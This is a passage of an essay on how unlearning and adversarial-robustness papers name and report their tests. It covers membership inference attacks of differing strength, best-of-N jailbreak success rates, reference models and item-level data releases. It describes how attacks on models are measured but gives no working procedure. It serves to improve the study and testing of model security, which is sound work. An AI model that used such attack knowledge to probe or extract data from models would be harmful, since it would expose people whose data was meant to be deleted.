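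Even the heading "population attack" leaves open whether the attack uses shadow models, which of the model's outputs it reads and which images it tests. Some researchers train a classifier to separate retained images from test images, apply it to the forget set and report how often it labels those images "training data". Jia and colleagues run nearly the same attack but report how often it labels them "unseen". The same result could therefore appear as 1% in one paper and 99% in another. A name that states what the evaluator counted, such as "share labelled unseen", would prevent this.

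Yoon and colleagues want to restrict a stronger term, "machine unlearning". Under their strict definition, papers that rely on WMDP, or that use TOFU without its retrained model, would have to call their result something else. Renaming takes no computing, but much of the field would have to do it, and other researchers want to reserve the same term for a different goal.

A team can state its guarantee without waiting for the field to agree on a word. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, prove limits on how far an unlearned model's outputs can be from the ideal ones. They say in their introduction that these limits are "averaged and not per-example privacy guarantees". The word "certified" should likewise appear with the radius and distance measure beside it.

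### The attacker, the effort and the judge

A short name can't describe the whole test, so some details have to go beside the number. The 2019 checklist *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* asks for a threat model. It argues that without one, a robustness claim is often either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole image.

The checklist also calls for reporting every attack setting and suggests simple checks, such as doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. That check would probably have exposed the weak evaluation of the models trained to disagree.

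Evaluators who report an attack success rate should also give the number of attempts per request, how they combined the attempts, which judge they used, and the judge's error rates. In the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, "89%, best of 392 responses" beside "31%, one response" would have warned most readers that the two rates weren't comparable. These details add one line of text, and the evaluator already knows most of them. Measuring the judge's error rates takes more work, because people have to label some responses.

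Evaluators can also name a stronger test that they did not run. Dine and Furon do this in a paragraph titled "Scope of this audit". For each forgotten image, their audit checks whether the unlearned model's output is closer to the retrained model's or to the original model's. They write that the test is weaker than U-LiRA and that readers should not take it as a privacy guarantee. They add that gradient ascent does well on the audit overall even though it destroys the model. Their own method uses almost no randomness, so an attacker who knew the procedure, the original model and all the training data could in principle work out which images it had unlearned.

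The same kind of sentence would have helped readers of the mixup inference paper, whose "adaptive" attack was much weaker than an attack through the whole defence. Such a sentence takes almost no effort to write, although a reviewer may hold the admission against the paper.

The sentence has to be where readers will see it. Dine and Furon mention U-LiRA's greater strength in an appendix, while the column in their main table is headed only "Audit". Their main text calls the audit a diagnostic and not a privacy guarantee, but someone who copies the column into another paper could easily leave that out.

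Stating the purpose of a weak test can also stop others from misusing it. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested some defences against an attacker who didn't know a defence was present, solely to show that the defences failed even then. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, they later regretted not making this purpose explicit, and they discourage researchers from citing their 2017 paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

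### A reference and a control

Yoon and colleagues ask every paper that claims unlearning to report a reference model and how it was made. If full retraining is impossible, the reference could come from a smaller retraining study or be the last version of the model saved before the forget set entered training. The paper should state what the substitute does and doesn't approximate. It should also compare the general performance of the unlearned model and the reference, since a retrained model may have lost some ability too.

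An experiment by Dine and Furon shows how much the choice of reference can change what a score means. Their classifier sorts CIFAR-10 images into vehicles and animals, and the forget set contains the airplanes. A model retrained without airplanes still labels 59.1% of them "vehicle", because they share some features with cars and ships. The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

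| Model | Deleted airplanes classified correctly | Distance from a retrained model, on the airplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 5.0 |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 0.010 |
| LDA-2C (one of Dine and Furon's methods) | 61.9% | 0.48 |
| SalUn (changes only the weights most responsible for the deleted data) | 0.8% | 7.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | About 2,400 |

Gradient ascent and SalUn both ended up further from the retrained model than the original model was, but a reader who saw only the accuracies and assumed that lower was better would choose gradient ascent. The 0.010 is the distance between independently retrained models, so it shows how much difference chance alone produces. Dine and Furon limited every method to 10% of the time that retraining takes, and some of the competing methods might have done better with more time.

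For membership tests on language models, the equivalent check is a control that never queries the model, like the blind attacks that Das and colleagues used. This control would have exposed the date problem in WikiMIA, and it takes very little computing. A reference model requires at least one more training run, which is infeasible for a frontier language model.

### Weak and strong tests in the same table

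Xiao and colleagues ran two membership attacks on each unlearned model and printed the results next to each other. Both attacks use shadow models, as LiRA does. The weaker attacker ignores unlearning and asks whether the model trained on the image. The stronger one, based on RULI, knows the unlearning method and asks whether the model trained on the image and then unlearned it. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 50%:

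| Model | Attacker who ignores unlearning | Attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.57% | 50.00% |
| Gradient ascent | 51.04% | 87.69% |
| SalUn | 51.87% | 92.38% |
| SCRUB | 52.23% | 68.67% |
| SALA (Xiao and colleagues' addition to SalUn) | 52.42% | 52.15% |

Under the weaker attack, all four unlearning methods look almost as private as retraining, and SALA ranks last. Under the stronger attack, only SALA comes close to the retrained model. Some of this advantage may be specific to the test, because SALA pushes each forgotten image's score toward the values that retrained models give, and the stronger attack uses the same kind of score. An attack that used other information might find more leakage.

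A team that has already trained shadow models for the strong attack can add the weak one fairly easily. Running the strong attack takes a lot of compute, but reporting its results would have corrected the impression left by many of the membership scores in unlearning papers.

Xiao and colleagues label the column for the weaker test "MIA efficacy" and cite Jia and colleagues for it, but the column reports an attack's accuracy, for which lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model scored 13.12% in Jia and colleagues' paper and 50.57% in Xiao and colleagues' paper. Putting the two figures in one table would compare different quantities.

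### Registries and item-level results

A registry of metrics could reveal when the same name is used for different formulas. Solanke recommends that every new benchmark include a registry listing exactly what each metric means, who or what judges the answers, how the results are combined and where the metric departs from its standard definition. The entry for "MIA efficacy" would list two formulas, and the entry for "attack success rate" would list many more.

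The main drawback of a registry is upkeep. Solanke found that 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks in the catalogue had stale code repositories, so many developers might neglect a registry too. The catalogue's documentation is also slightly behind, since the report on its complexity ratings covers an earlier list of 176 benchmarks.

Shared software can also help keep a metric's name tied to its test, because the code that produces the score contains the definition. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) offer a common framework for unlearning in models that handle both images and text, with a configuration file for each experiment that specifies how to compute the metrics. They also checked 13 metrics on models whose exposure to the target knowledge they had controlled. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected that exposure best, but it was less reliable after they compressed the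 models or trained them further.

Chen and colleagues' framework still leaves some ambiguity, because it uses TOFU's term "forget quality" for a group of measures that includes the original test, ROUGE-L and multiple-choice accuracy. A reader who knows only the TOFU definition would need to look up the new one.

The most demanding proposal is to publish the result for every test item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be the default wherever it is legal and ethical. The paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, and uses it to find faults that an average would hide. One is in the bAbI benchmark's test of basic deduction, which asks questions such as which animal a wolf called Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions by which models got them right, all those with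 the answer "sheep" fell into one group and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" into another. Success seems to have depended partly on which animal a model tended to name.

Item-level results would also have solved the problem of two attacks that each leave a classifier with 70% robust accuracy, because anyone could have counted the images it still classified correctly under both attacks.

Publishing these results doesn't require running the test again, but somebody has to convert, check and upload them. Developers might also train on published test items. The paper suggests delayed release or access for verified researchers, and argues that a public record makes such training easier to detect. Responses to safety tests may also contain dangerous instructions, and a list of unlearned records could reveal who had asked for deletion.

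Code and trained models are useful for the same reason. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

### "MIA: 0.99" rewritten

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest three steps for deciding what a score can support: identify what the claim is about, state the claim explicitly, and check whether the evidence fits it. For example, success on Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. They add that a measurement too weak for a broad claim may still support a narrower one.

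The entry "MIA: 0.99" can support a claim about one simple attack. Suppose again that the forget set has 1,000 images, that a retrained model scores 0.60, and that both models label 60% of fresh images "unseen". An accurate version of the row, with the reference below it, would be:

| Model | Deleted images labelled "unseen" | Fresh images labelled "unseen" | Accuracy of the attack | Per-example attack |
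|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 99% | 60% | 69.5% | Not run |
| Retrained | 60% | 60% | 50% | Not run |

The caption could read:

> This table shows the results of a simple membership attack on 1,000 deleted and 1,000 fresh images. The attacker sees only the model's confidence in the correct label and applies one threshold to every image. The attacker guesses "deleted" for each image labelled "unseen". A random guess would be right 50% of the time. Results closer to the retrained model's are better. This attack is weaker than a per-example attack such as U-LiRA, so the table does not show that any particular image is safe.

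The original entry looked like a near-perfect pass, but the new row shows a leak that even a crude attacker could exploit. Producing that row takes only one retrained model and some fresh images. With 1,000 images, the sampling error on the 60% figures is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a 39-point gap. Another retrained model might score somewhat differently, so a careful team would train several and report the range.

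### Whether checklists change what researchers do

Research on image classifiers gives some indication of how well reporting rules work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* called for adaptive attacks in February 2019, and by 2020 nearly all defence papers reported one. The paper's checklist may have helped, but such reports were already becoming more common. Researchers also seem to have adopted the term "adaptive attack" faster than the practice, since Tramèr and colleagues could still break every defence they examined.

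The checklist's first item is "Do not mindlessly follow this list", and it describes its items as neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. Some of the strongest defences of the time didn't meet every item, and a useless defence could meet them all.

Bean and colleagues built an interactive checklist from the faults they found in 445 benchmarks, to help designers show that a benchmark measures what it should. It might have prompted WikiMIA's designers to ask whether something other than membership could produce a high score. But the checklist is meant for people who create benchmarks, not for those who later reuse a metric. Salaudeen and colleagues doubt that any single checklist can settle whether a test is valid, since psychologists are still improving intelligence tests after more than a century of work.

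### Objections to stricter naming

An accurate name can be short enough to keep tables readable, and most of the detail can go in the caption. "Unseen rate" takes up little more room than "MIA", and a reader who has never heard of membership inference is less likely to misunderstand it.

A new name also makes it harder to find earlier results and compare methods with them. This is a real drawback when the computation has stayed the same, but researchers can reduce it by giving the old name once in the caption. When the computation has changed, as with the two versions of "MIA efficacy", the old comparison was already wrong. Teams that need to compare their results with earlier papers can report the old test's results in a second column beside those of the stronger test.

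The most serious objection to such rules is the burden on small groups. Requiring a test as large as Hayes and colleagues' would favor large companies, but requiring an accurate name and the words "not run" would not, provided that reviewers accept the admission. If reviewers reject papers that admit to a weak test and accept papers that hide one, researchers will learn to leave the admission out.

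Versions of the strong tests that need less compute would help too. Xiao and colleagues use a single training run to estimate how a model scores each image with and without training on it. They train two branches on opposite halves of the data and then merge them. On CIFAR-10, the estimated average scores for images outside the training data correlated at 0.92 with those from 64 separately trained models. They built the method to improve unlearning and did not test it for running attacks. An attacker would also need to know how models score an image after unlearning it, which this method doesn't estimate.

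Finally, a test that is strong today may be weak in a few years. Researchers once relied on the Fast Gradient Sign attack, which takes a single step, although its inventors proposed it to illustrate a property of neural networks, not as a strong test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes the date of its last update because the common mistakes were expected to change.

Labels such as "strong attack" or "state-of-the-art MIA" are best avoided because they become wrong when better attacks appear. A name that identifies the computation and its version stays accurate longer. For example, RobustBench's "AutoAttack robust accuracy" will still be correct after someone invents a better attack, but its "best known robust accuracy" will need updating.
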